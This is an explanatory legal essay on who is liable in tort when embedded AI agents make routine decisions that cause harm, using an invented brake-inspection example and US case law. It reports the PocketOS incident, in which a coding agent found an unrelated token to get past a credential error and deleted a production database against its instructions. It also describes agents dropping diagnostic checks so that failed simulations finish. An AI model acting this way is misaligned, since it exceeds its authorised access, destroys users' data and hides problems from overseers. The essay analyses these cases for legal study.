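# Who is accountable when an AI agent's routine decision causes harm

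## What counts as a routine decision by an embedded agent, and who could answer for it?

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out a series of actions for its user without constant supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model connected to other software, so the model's output can send a message, change a record or place an order. Organisations now let agents route vehicles, draw up schedules, choose contractors and decide when maintenance can wait. Some of these choices injure people, who must then work out who is accountable. They mostly have to rely on tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation without having a contract with the defendant.

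An embedded agent is an AI system built into an organisation's operations that makes and carries out decisions without a person ordering each one. A routine decision is a frequent, seemingly low-stakes choice, such as a route, a schedule or a deferred repair, that nobody normally reviews individually. The boundaries are blurred, and Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, treats agency as a matter of degree, depending on how loosely the user can state the goal, how much the system can do and how far it adapts along the way. Software that moves a truck's inspection date after weighing the truck's workload against the workshop's queue counts as an embedded agent, while a calendar program that books every truck in at a fixed interval does not.

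Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email can read the draft before deciding whether to send it, but someone who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight leaves the search, comparison and payment to the software. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) argues that when an agent takes these steps itself, the user may not really have chosen what caused the harm, and the developer may not have foreseen it in any detail. Yao suggests that courts look in the agent's logs for the point where it departed from what the user had authorised. This works well for Yao's own examples, such as an agent that was supposed to arrange meetings at Davos and overnight committed its user to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. It is less useful for routine decisions, where there may be no departure to find. Postponing some inspections is part of the job for an agent that schedules them, so every log entry looks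 like something it was authorised to do.

These harms also differ from the usual AI accident in that the decisions are very many, each looks defensible alone, and nobody is watching when the agent makes them. The harm shows up only as a slightly higher accident rate. DeBardeleben (2026) gives a parallel from scientific computing in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. An agent ordered to rescue a failed physics simulation can loosen a tolerance or drop a diagnostic check, which lets the run finish but hides the evidence of a real problem. DeBardeleben notes that some such failures are obvious, while others appear only after repeated small decisions.

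### The PocketOS deletion

A well-documented incident from April 2026 has some of these features but not others. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depended on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident that weekend in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. To get past it, the agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains,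 but it gave access to everything in the account. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, which were in the same volume.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete the database, and its standing instructions ruled out destructive commands unless the user requested them. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that PocketOS had its data back by Monday.

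The companies involved disagreed about some of the causes. Crane blamed Cursor for failed guardrails and Railway for running a deletion without confirmation, and wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied that tokens limited to a single project did exist, but conceded that the steps for creating a token had not made this choice obvious. Railway also conceded that users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its dashboard but no time to undo one made through its API, and it has since extended the delay to both. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic appeared to have commented. If the loss had been lasting, a rental firm's customer would have faced at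 least four companies with some part in it, including PocketOS itself, which had kept the token where the agent could find it.

PocketOS was an easy case in two respects. The damage was obvious, and Crane was writing to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The losses were also limited to data and business, and no one was hurt. That matters in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that US judges have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses than for injury or property damage. A badly timed brake inspection, by contrast, goes unnoticed at first, and any loss it later causes is physical.

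### A worked example: postponed brake inspections

Suppose a trucking company with 10,000 trucks uses an embedded agent to schedule their brake inspections. The agent makes 200,000 short deferrals a year, an average of 20 per truck, and each saves the company $40. A deferral raises the chance of a brake-failure crash between the original inspection date and the new one from 2 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. A crash costs its victims $5 million on average. All of these figures are invented.

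| Over one year | Inspections on time | Inspections deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash in each window | 2 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Crashes across 200,000 windows | 4 | 6 |
| Harm to victims | $20 million | $30 million |
| Saving to the carrier | none | $8 million |

The agent's deferrals therefore add two crashes and $10 million of harm a year, while saving $8 million. Each deferral saves $40 but adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $5 million loss, which is $50 of expected harm. The harm slightly exceeds the savings, and it falls on strangers on the road while the carrier keeps the $8 million, unless the law shifts some of the loss back to the carrier.

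Hardly anyone inside the company is in a position to notice. Only three of every 100,000 deferrals end in a brake-failure crash, so a supervisor who reviewed a few hundred would almost certainly find nothing wrong with any of them. The yearly total is not much more help, because crashes this rare vary a good deal by chance. A fleet that averages four a year will have six or more in roughly one year out of five, so a safety director could reasonably put six crashes down to bad luck. A single agent applies the same slightly wrong tendency to every truck. Human planners might have postponed the same inspections, but a fleet of this size would need many planners, and some would be more cautious than others.

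The case involves five parties. The developer is the company that trained the AI model. The integrator built the model into the fleet software that the carrier uses. The carrier is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own operations. The carrier's maintenance manager approves the deferrals in bulk without reviewing each one. The motorist, whom one of the trucks hits when its brakes fail, has no contract with any of the others.

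Interface calls this the "many hands" problem: when several companies each contribute a stage, the injured person may struggle to prove that any one of them caused the harm. It would shift responsibility from users towards developers as agents become more autonomous, a model it takes from British law on self-driving cars, which shields the person in the seat once the car is driving itself. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, also regards the developer as generally best placed to reduce the risk, but wants users to be held responsible when they understood the danger and went ahead. The self-driving comparison seems to fit the carrier poorly, because a passenger can't check how the car brakes, while the carrier has the maintenance records and crash reports for 10,000 trucks and chose which decisions to hand over.

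### What the motorist would have to prove

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case. The default claim is negligence, which means liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The motorist ordinarily has to prove all four of its elements.

- Duty: the defendant owed the motorist a duty of care. This part is fairly easy against the carrier. The duty does not depend on a contract, and an article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, describes it as owed to everyone whom a company's activities foreseeably put at risk. Other road users plainly qualify.
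- Breach: the defendant fell short of reasonable care, which courts judge by what a sensible company would have done in its place.
- Causation: the breach has to be a but-for cause, one without which the crash would not have happened, and also a proximate cause, one connected closely enough to the harm for the law to attach liability to it.
- Damage: the motorist suffered a loss of a kind that courts recognise. Physical injury is the clearest kind there is.

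Proximate cause usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the injury. For routine decisions, this seems to be less of an obstacle than many writers expect. Although Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI systems can act in ways that nobody programmed and nobody could entirely foresee, anyone in the business could foresee that delayed brake inspections tend to lead to crashes, even without knowing which truck would crash. But-for cause is much harder for the motorist to prove, since on the invented figures four of the six crashes would have happened anyway.

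Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply the rule to a short list of situations, including abnormally dangerous activities. The best-known example is product liability, the liability of a maker or seller for harm caused by a defective product. Here the motorist would bring the claim against the integrator or the developer, and would have to show that a commercial seller sold a product, that it was already defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused the injury. One reason courts give for the rule is that a business can bear or insure against such a loss more easily than the person it injures. Herbosch notes, though, that courts usually treat harmful AI outputs as design defects, and for those they commonly weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, which brings back much of the negligence inquiry.

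Vicarious liability is the liability of one party, usually an employer, for another's wrongful act. If an employee on company business carelessly causes a collision, the employer may have to pay, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The maintenance manager is an employee, so if approving deferrals in bulk was careless, the motorist can hold the carrier liable for the manager's carelessness.

The agent itself cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person. It owns nothing, so it cannot pay a judgment, and no court can order it to do anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "An AI agent can owe nothing, so the duty must be relocated," and predicts that courts will treat an agent as the instrument of whoever deployed it. Some scholars have proposed giving AI systems legal personality, but Herbosch thinks that negligence and product liability law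 can handle present agents with modest adjustment. Even if the motorist could sue the software, the suit would recover nothing unless someone had first set aside money to pay its damages.

Yao reports that California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence. The statute leaves open how the developer, the integrator and the carrier should divide the damages.

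Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal from three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, to borrow from medieval English law on dogs. Like an AI system, a dog cannot be sued, but its owner can. The researchers would sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether an identifiable owner controls them, with stricter rules for more dangerous systems. The fleet agent has an owner, but its level of danger is less clear. A single deferral is almost harmless, while a year's work adds two serious crashes. Any scheme that grades agents by risk therefore has to specify whether it measures the risk of one decision or of all an agent's decisions over a period.

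### Compensation, punishment and explanation

People who ask who is accountable for such a crash may want quite different things, because the word is used loosely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. Three meanings of the word matter for the motorist.

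Accountability as compensation means someone pays for the injury. Tort law does this reasonably well once a claim succeeds, and the money covers the hospital bill whether it comes from the carrier, the integrator or an insurer.

Accountability as punishment means that someone suffers for having done wrong. In exceptional cases, courts can add punitive damages for particularly bad conduct. But the agent that postponed the inspection has nothing to lose. DeBardeleben calls this the accountability asymmetry. A human planner deciding whether to cut corners is influenced by the risk of losing a job or a career, whereas the consequences of an agent's decision fall afterwards on the people and institutions around it. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that this will leave a "retribution gap". As *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* explains his argument, people want to see somebody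 punished for a harm, but with autonomous systems there may be nobody who justly deserves it. Compensation may not close the gap, since *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* suggests that many people would find compulsory insurance insufficient. But Danaher's argument depends on no human being justly to blame. That is doubtful in the brake example, because people at the carrier decided to let software postpone safety checks and decided how closely to watch it. The more likely danger is that the blame falls on the manager whose name is on the approvals.

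Accountability as explanation means that someone has to give reasons. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) counts an agent as accountable to a forum only if the forum can ask it for information, discuss the answer and impose a sanction, and finds that too much of today's AI meets none of these conditions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes being answerable, which means having to justify what one did, from being blameworthy, which follows only if the justification fails. The Congressional Research Service lists the purposes of tort law as compensation, deterrence and punishment. Explanation is not on that list, though a lawsuit may force someone to give one.

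When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted PocketOS's volume, it generated a list of the rules it had broken, which Crane published as a written confession. The list may or may not reflect what caused the deletion, and it had no consequences for the agent. The useful explanations came from Crane and Railway, who could say why a token for web domains gave access to the whole account and why a deletion ran without delay, and could change both.

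The motorist would need an explanation of that second kind. The truck's log entry would accurately show a short deferral that saved $40, but not why the carrier accepted 200,000 such deferrals a year, or whether anyone had compared the saving with the crashes. DeBardeleben accepts that the organisation is the right party to hold responsible, but warns that liability applies mainly after the event unless the organisation has already turned it into preventive controls and evidence for later review. A carrier without such evidence could compensate the motorist in full but be unable to explain why the brakes had gone unchecked.

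## When is the company using the agent negligent?

The carrier owes other road users a duty of care. To win a negligence claim, the motorist must first show that the carrier breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care when it let software postpone brake inspections. American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from a case about a sunken barge.

In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, lay in a row of six at a Manhattan pier. Two men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines so that the tug could reach another barge. The lines gave way, the row drifted off, and a tanker's propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C*. Tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the row broke loose. The owner wanted compensation, and the court had to decide whether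 the owner had itself been careless by leaving the barge unattended.

Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, answered that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner is careless to omit a precaution when

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula and offered it only to make the idea clearer. He wrote that the danger grows when a storm threatens or a harbour is crowded. But he added that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and that an attendant has to go ashore at times. The court held only that this owner should have had someone on board during working hours, in a harbour busy with wartime traffic. The owner recovered all its losses from the collision but only two-thirds of those from the sinking.

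Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one economists now use. Economists usually ask whether a little more care would have cost less than the harm it prevented, and that version is easier to apply to the carrier.

### The arithmetic of a deferral

The carrier did not take the precaution of inspecting each truck on its original date. Deferring an inspection saves $40 (B) but adds a 1 in 100,000 chance (P) of a $5 million loss (L), which is $50 of expected harm. Since B is less than P × L, reasonable care required the inspection.

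Only the risk added by deferring an inspection counts toward negligence. The chance of a crash during a deferral is 3 in 100,000, for an expected harm of $150. Of that, $100 would remain if the carrier inspected every truck on time, so the deferral adds $50.

The policy fails the test only narrowly. It would pass if the average crash cost less than $4 million, or if a deferral added less than 0.8 in 100,000 to the risk. A real carrier would not have such exact figures, so both sides would hire experts to argue about them. The $50 of expected harm is also an average. Hand's remark about storms and crowded harbours applies to trucks too, because postponing an inspection presumably adds more risk for a heavily loaded truck in the mountains than for one that makes short trips on flat roads. A carrier that postponed only the inspections that were safer to delay might keep much of its saving without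 being negligent.

### Looking for the breach in the policy

If a court examined only the deferral on the truck that hit the motorist, it would probably find nothing wrong. The carelessness lies in adopting a rule that loses an average of $10 each time and applying it 200,000 times a year, which costs the carrier and the public a combined $2 million. A court can examine each of the few decisions people at the carrier made that led to this: which agent to buy, what objective to give it, what it may decide, how to test it, what to monitor and how to respond to warnings. Lawfare similarly describes negligence claims as holding creators of AI responsible for careless design, testing, deployment and maintenance, and users responsible for careless use of systems that others have trained.

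The objective the carrier gave the agent probably matters most. If the carrier told it to keep maintenance costs down and trucks on the road, the agent would count the $40 but not the $50, because the $50 falls on strangers. In effect, the carrier supplied B and left out P and L. Adding an estimated crash cost to the objective would have taken little effort, and an agent that weighed that cost correctly would have stopped making the average deferral.

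Limits on the agent's authority are cruder, but their absence is easier to prove because it would show in the software's settings. The carrier could have barred any deferral after a driver complained about the brakes, or a second deferral in a row.

The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, describes a hypothetical company that sells navigation software for self-driving vehicles without adequately testing it around construction zones. A vehicle accelerates at a road closure and injures a pedestrian. According to the analysis, the company breached its duty of care by not testing the software adequately, so the pedestrian does not have to show that the software's choice to accelerate was itself negligent. The carrier could likewise have tested its agent on old maintenance records before giving it control of the schedule.

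Crashes are too rare to reveal a problem quickly, but the carrier can also monitor brake wear, because mechanics can measure the brakes when each postponed inspection eventually takes place. By comparing wear at late and punctual inspections, the carrier could detect a small deterioration long before it showed up in the accident rate. If the carrier then cancelled the riskiest deferrals and prevented just one of the two extra crashes, it would avoid $5 million of harm a year, far more than the measurements are likely to cost.

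Having someone check every deferral would prevent few crashes, because nobody can see an added risk of 1 in 100,000 in a log entry. Many people would still think of this precaution first, and Htin observes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that regulators have instinctively responded to opaque AI by calling for a human being. The carrier could afford the checks, since reviewing 200,000 deferrals a year at one minute each would take about 3,300 hours, roughly the work of two full-time employees. But Hand's formula does not require even a cheap precaution if it leaves the risk unchanged. The manager's bulk approvals are therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than they look, unless some entries carried an obvious warning, such as a driver's complaint.

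In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest a way to connect the software's behaviour with these human choices. Courts would treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of the standard of care, and trace it back to the developers, deployers and users who shaped it. If an agent could postpone inspections without limit, that would be evidence against whoever configured it that way.

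This approach makes the case more expensive for the motorist, who needs the carrier's internal records and an expert to interpret them. Herbosch warns that victims know far less about a system's performance than the companies that develop and use it. The motorist must also prove separately that the faulty policy caused this particular crash.

### Following industry custom

The carrier might reply that every large fleet now schedules maintenance this way. Hand had dealt with a similar argument 15 years before *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of a radio forecast. A later forecast predicted worse weather, but the two tugs missed it because their radios weren't working. The radios belonged to the tugs' masters, and the tug company neither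 supplied nor supervised them. Only one company on the coast routinely equipped its tugs with radios.

Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but held that an industry cannot set its own standard, because the whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device. "Courts must in the end say what is required," Hand wrote. The tug company was liable for not providing suitable radios, which were cheap and fairly reliable and warned of dangers that the crew could not learn about any other way.

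The decision is slightly weaker authority than its language suggests. Hand noted that the industry had no settled custom about radios, so the court did not have to reject one. *Carroll Towing* then left open whether harbour custom might decide if an attendant had to stay on board at night. Custom therefore remains evidence of reasonable care, and its weight seems to depend on the reasons behind it. Other fleets' practice would help the carrier a good deal if they had measured their brakes and found that short deferrals did no harm, but very little if they had all bought the same software and none had checked the effect of deferrals.

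*The T.J. Hooper* also weakens the defense that a company did not know about a risk. The masters did not know that worse weather was coming, but this did not excuse the company, because they would have known if they had had a working radio. A carrier that never compared late inspections with punctual ones is in much the same position.

### Whether AI errors defeat the negligence standard

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, doubts that negligence law will keep compensating people injured by AI. The paper is mainly about tools that advise people such as doctors and financial advisers. These users already owe a duty of care, so the difficulty is mostly in showing that they breached it.

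Negligence requires that more care would have prevented the harm. Selbst argues that whether it would have depends on what the AI is for. Some systems copy human abilities, and if one of them mistakes a bus for a dog, anybody can see the error. Others are useful because they find patterns that people cannot. Even a doctor who knows that such a system is sometimes wrong may be unable to tell whether a surprising recommendation is an error or an insight, and more care with that patient would not help. Errors then stop being the user's fault and become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology," and the injured patient loses in court.

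Selbst adds that people have limited attention and reaction times, that AI brings software vulnerabilities into decisions that did not previously involve software, and that its errors may harm some groups more than others. Courts normally learn what to expect of a new technology as they become familiar with it. Selbst thinks corporate secrecy and the speed of AI development may prevent them from doing so with AI, and that legislatures would at least have to require interpretable and transparent systems.

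Selbst's argument fits the maintenance manager better than the carrier. A doctor can learn little about one patient from an error rate, but a carrier can use one to estimate roughly how many trucks will crash as a result of 200,000 decisions, even though it cannot know which ones. It can then change the policy. Mechanics can also check the agent's work afterwards, which is often impossible with a medical prediction. Selbst's concern would be more serious if the integrator concealed how the agent chose its deferrals, or replaced the underlying model every few months, so that last year's brake measurements described an agent no longer in use.

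Other scholars have more confidence in the courts. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, acknowledges that opaque systems make it hard to link a harm to a human wrongdoer, but thinks tort doctrines are flexible enough to handle this, as they have handled earlier inventions. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that rules for particular technologies tend to entrench large companies and go out of date, while general tort principles last. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that developers should not escape liability merely because an agent caused harm in a novel or obscure way. These arguments do not resolve Selbst's point about errors that no user could have caught. Even Herbosch, who thinks existing law needs only modest adjustment, says the Hand test is hard to apply to AI, partly because it may be unclear whether a harm came from poor development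 or from the ordinary imperfection of a good system.

Some risk remains even after everyone has taken reasonable care. Suppose each deferral saved $60 instead of $40. The agent would still add two crashes a year, and strangers would still bear $10 million of harm, but the policy would now pass Hand's test and the carrier would owe them nothing. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger from agents. *Just Strict Liability* argues that it is not. It holds that anyone who hands work to a machine that cannot perceive or act like a human has failed to give others proper care, even if the delegation was reasonable, and should compensate them without proof of fault. That would give the motorist a simpler claim, but it would also make the carrier pay for harm from delegations that were worth making,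 which supporters of the negligence standard would count against it.

### Comparing the agent with a person or another computer

Abbott (2018) argues in *The Reasonable Computer* that strict liability for machines discourages automation even when it would reduce accidents. The supplier of a machine that injures someone is likely to face strict liability, whereas a person who causes the same injury usually pays only if they were careless. The main example is driving, where human error contributes to 94 percent of crashes.

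Under Abbott's proposal, a supplier that could show its autonomous system was safer than a reasonable person would be liable only for negligence. The court would judge the computer's conduct much as it would a human driver's, instead of examining the design, and the supplier would pay damages if that conduct was negligent. Later, once computers were safer than people and practical to use in their place, courts would hold human defendants to the computer's standard. People could still do the work themselves, but they might be liable even if they did their best.

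Abbott's first step concerns suppliers, so it would mainly help the integrator and the developer. A carrier would also like its agent to be compared with a careful human, but that comparison works badly for routine decisions. A careful human planner might well have made any one of the 200,000 deferrals, so a court that judged them one at a time would find no negligence in any of them and never consider the two extra crashes.

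*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing injury rates. An algorithm would count as negligent if it caused injuries more often than the average for all human and AI actors in the same activity. The standard would rise as algorithms improved, and it would work even where few comparable algorithms existed. The test would compare the carrier's rate, six crashes in 200,000 deferral windows, with the rate for fleets in general. But if most fleets used agents that postponed too many inspections, the average would get worse and a careless carrier would look normal, a weakness Hand identified in *The T.J. Hooper*. The comparison also leaves out what a precaution costs, so it cannot show that a carrier with an average record ignored an easy improvement.

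### Using a better agent, or refusing to use one

Suppose that the carrier's human planners had postponed inspections even more often than the agent and caused more than six crashes a year. Replacing them with the agent would have made the roads safer, and the carrier could fairly cite that as evidence of care. But the carrier could still be negligent, because inspecting on time would prevent $10 million of harm for $8 million, and it could have used the agent for the rest of its scheduling without letting it postpone brake inspections. Hand's formula compares what the carrier did with the other options it had, and keeping its old planners was only one of them.

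An agent might also schedule most trucks better than a person would but misjudge those that work in mountains, and a good average can hide those errors. A carrier that chooses a good system therefore still needs to monitor it. Selbst objects on related grounds to moving such cases into product liability, because defendants could then disclaim their duties "by buying a fancier computer and making the manufacturer liable."

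Declining to use an agent could also, in principle, become negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a court held a company liable for lacking a device that most of its competitors also lacked. Abbott cites a later case, *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which a Washington court held that the customary standard in ophthalmology did not excuse a failure to test for glaucoma. A court following these decisions would ask whether the software was affordable and reliable, and whether it prevented accidents that a carrier could not prevent more simply. A carrier with 10,000 trucks would find it harder to justify going without the software than one with ten.

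The radio in *The T.J. Hooper*, however, only gave the master information and left the decision to him. Its nearest equivalent is a program that warns of worn brakes, not an agent with authority to postpone inspections. Courts could reasonably expect carriers to use warning software well before they expected anyone to adopt such an agent.

### Blaming the agent

A carrier might instead argue that the agent made the decision on its own, so the company did not cause the harm. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred this defence since 1 January 2026, whether the developer, the integrator or the carrier raises it. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted."

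The statute is certainly narrow. It expressly lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that another person or company was at fault. The legislature added this passage in September 2025, after the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the earlier text might exclude all evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation or other parties' fault. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) had already said that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims. TechNet also feared that the bill would create strict liability, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) replied that the bill left the basis of liability unchanged and removed a theoretical defence that was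 unlikely to succeed.

The Senate committee knew of no defendant that had used the defence successfully. It cited an attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$812.

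It is unclear how far a defendant can rely on foreseeability. According to the legislature's final analysis, the bill is meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system acted unforeseeably, yet the statute preserves evidence about foreseeability. A defendant apparently may not simply blame the agent, but may argue that it could not have expected the agent to act as it did. Courts will have to decide when that argument amounts to blaming the agent.

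Foreseeability is a poor defence for the carrier under either reading, because the danger of late brake inspections is obvious. The statute leaves the carrier two better options. It could argue that the integrator shares the blame for supplying an agent whose objective was badly chosen. It could also require the motorist to show that this crash was not one of the four that would have happened anyway.

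## Is the agent's act charged to the company or to the employee supervising it?

To win a negligence claim against the carrier, the motorist must show that its people set up or monitored the agent carelessly. The motorist would have an easier case if the law automatically charged the agent's decisions to the carrier, as it does with an employee's mistakes at work. The carrier may prefer to blame the maintenance manager, whose approval is on every deferral.

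### How a company answers for its workers

The main form of vicarious liability is *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), which makes employers liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of employment. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work and is best placed to train, watch and discipline the people who do it.

An employer is still liable when an employee departs slightly from the job. Yao describes the old distinction between a detour and a frolic. A truck driver who goes a few streets out of the way for lunch is on a detour, and the employer remains liable. A driver who takes the truck to another state to visit friends is on a frolic, and the employer usually is not liable.

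Businesses are traditionally not liable for what their independent contractors do, except in unusual circumstances, according to *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020). Control distinguishes employees from contractors. In this branch of law, an "agent" is anyone who acts for another party, the principal, and the word has nothing to do with AI. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, defines an employee as an agent whose principal controls the manner and means of the work, or has the right to. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) stresses that the right is enough, even if the employer hardly ever uses it.

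One of the exceptions for contractors is that nobody can hand off the duty to keep a vehicle's brakes in safe order by hiring someone else to do the work. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a car's brakes failed because a mechanic had overhauled them badly, and the California Supreme Court held the driver liable for the resulting collision even though the driver had not been careless. A carrier in California would therefore struggle to argue that its fleet software was an outside contractor whose mistakes it was not liable for. The court refused to impose strict liability, however, so the driver was liable only because the mechanic had been negligent.

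### Treating the agent like an employee

Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, proposes that a company should answer for an algorithm as it would for a human employee whenever it has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. The carrier seems to meet both conditions. It sets the agent's objective, can restrict it or switch it off, and keeps the $8 million a year that the deferrals save. The integrator and the developer also have some control, because they can update the software and the model, and both earn fees, so an algorithm might have several employers. Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, sets out criteria for any such liability scheme, including good outcomes for victims and a realistic chance of adoption, and concludes that most of the available schemes fail them.

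In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In some areas of law, liability depends on a person's actual intent, so a company might avoid it by using software, which has no intentions. Ayres and Balkin argue that these rules depend on actual intent mainly to protect human freedom. For example, a speaker who feared liability for every honest mistake might stay silent. Because a program has no freedom to protect, the law can presume that it intends the foreseeable results of its actions, or hold its users to an objective standard such as reasonable care. They conclude that, in general, replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

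Vicarious liability holds one party liable for another's wrong, so someone must first have done wrong. A human planner who carelessly postpones an inspection breaches a duty to other road users, but software has no duties. *Tort Law and AI* (2024), a handbook chapter on vicarious liability, treats this as a gap in the law, because an AI system cannot commit a tort, and proposes that legislatures fill it by statute. Basing the company's liability on a programmer's carelessness instead will often fail, because the programmers usually work for the integrator or the developer, and the agent may postpone too many inspections even if none of them made a mistake. Lior correctly counts *respondeat superior* among the doctrines that AI has not displaced, but the doctrine still requires an employee who did wrong.

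Ayres and Balkin's own example shows how hard it is to assign liability without finding a wrongful human act. In their example, a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. They reject the comparison with a careless journalist and instead ask whether the model's designers took reasonable care, as a court would with a badly designed product. That makes the wrongful act a human choice again and leaves little need for vicarious liability.

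A court could instead ask whether a person who did the agent's job in the same way would have been careless. This comparison helps the motorist only if the court considers all 200,000 deferrals together, because any single one would again look harmless. If 50 human planners had shared the work, each would have made 4,000 deferrals a year and caused, on average, one extra crash every 25 years. None of them would have learned from experience that the deferrals did harm. A single employee who made every deferral and had the whole fleet's brake records would have far less excuse.

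### Dividing liability by who planned what

Yao's interaction-based framework tries to avoid a single answer for all agents. It classifies each harmful step by who planned it:

| Who planned the step | Closest human relationship | Who would usually be liable |
|---|---|---|
| A person controlled each step | Using a tool | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| A person set the goal and the AI chose the means | Hiring a contractor | The developer or deployer that left the agent unconstrained |
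| The AI gave advice and a person acted on it | Consulting an expert | The person, if the system disclosed its uncertainty; the developer, if it did not |
| The AI pursued a goal nobody gave it | An employee on a frolic | The developer, for a defective design |

To classify a harmful step, the court would check the logs for a goal set by a person, a chain of smaller goals connecting that goal to the step, permission for the step, and, if the step was high-risk, confirmation from a person. High-risk steps include those that are irreversible or affect third parties.

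For a brake deferral, the first three are easy to find. The carrier wanted low costs and trucks on the road, postponing inspections served that goal, and the software allowed it. Confirmation is harder. Every deferral puts other road users at slightly more risk, and the manager confirmed this one along with hundreds of others. Yao concedes that people may become so used to confirmation requests that they stop reading them. Yao has also not yet tested the framework against court decisions.

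The comparison with a contractor could also reward neglect, since the less a company tells its agent about how to do a job, the less it would have to answer for. This is less of a problem in the carrier's case, because Yao would hold a deployer liable for leaving an agent unconstrained, and the carrier is the deployer as well as the user. The Restatement also counts a right of control that goes unused. Chang notes that employers who buy hiring software can cancel the contract, reconfigure or disable features, audit the results and overrule individual decisions. If the carrier can do the same with its fleet software, it has kept a right of control.

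### What *Moffatt* and *Mobley* decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the chatbot case that the California Senate committee cited. The chatbot's answer about bereavement fares linked to a page that contradicted it. The small-claims tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why the passenger, Jake Moffatt, should have known that one part of the website was reliable and another was not.

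The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz reads the case as a sign that companies will not be able to disclaim responsibility for AI tools they chose to deploy. That prediction is sensible, but it goes further than the decision. The tribunal found the airline itself careless, so it did not have to decide whether a company is vicariously liable for software. The claim also concerned a misleading statement to a customer, whereas the motorist has no relationship with the carrier. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, even in British Columbia.

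In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a software supplier, but none of the employers he had applied to. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and got none of them, often being rejected within minutes. Federal employment discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent.

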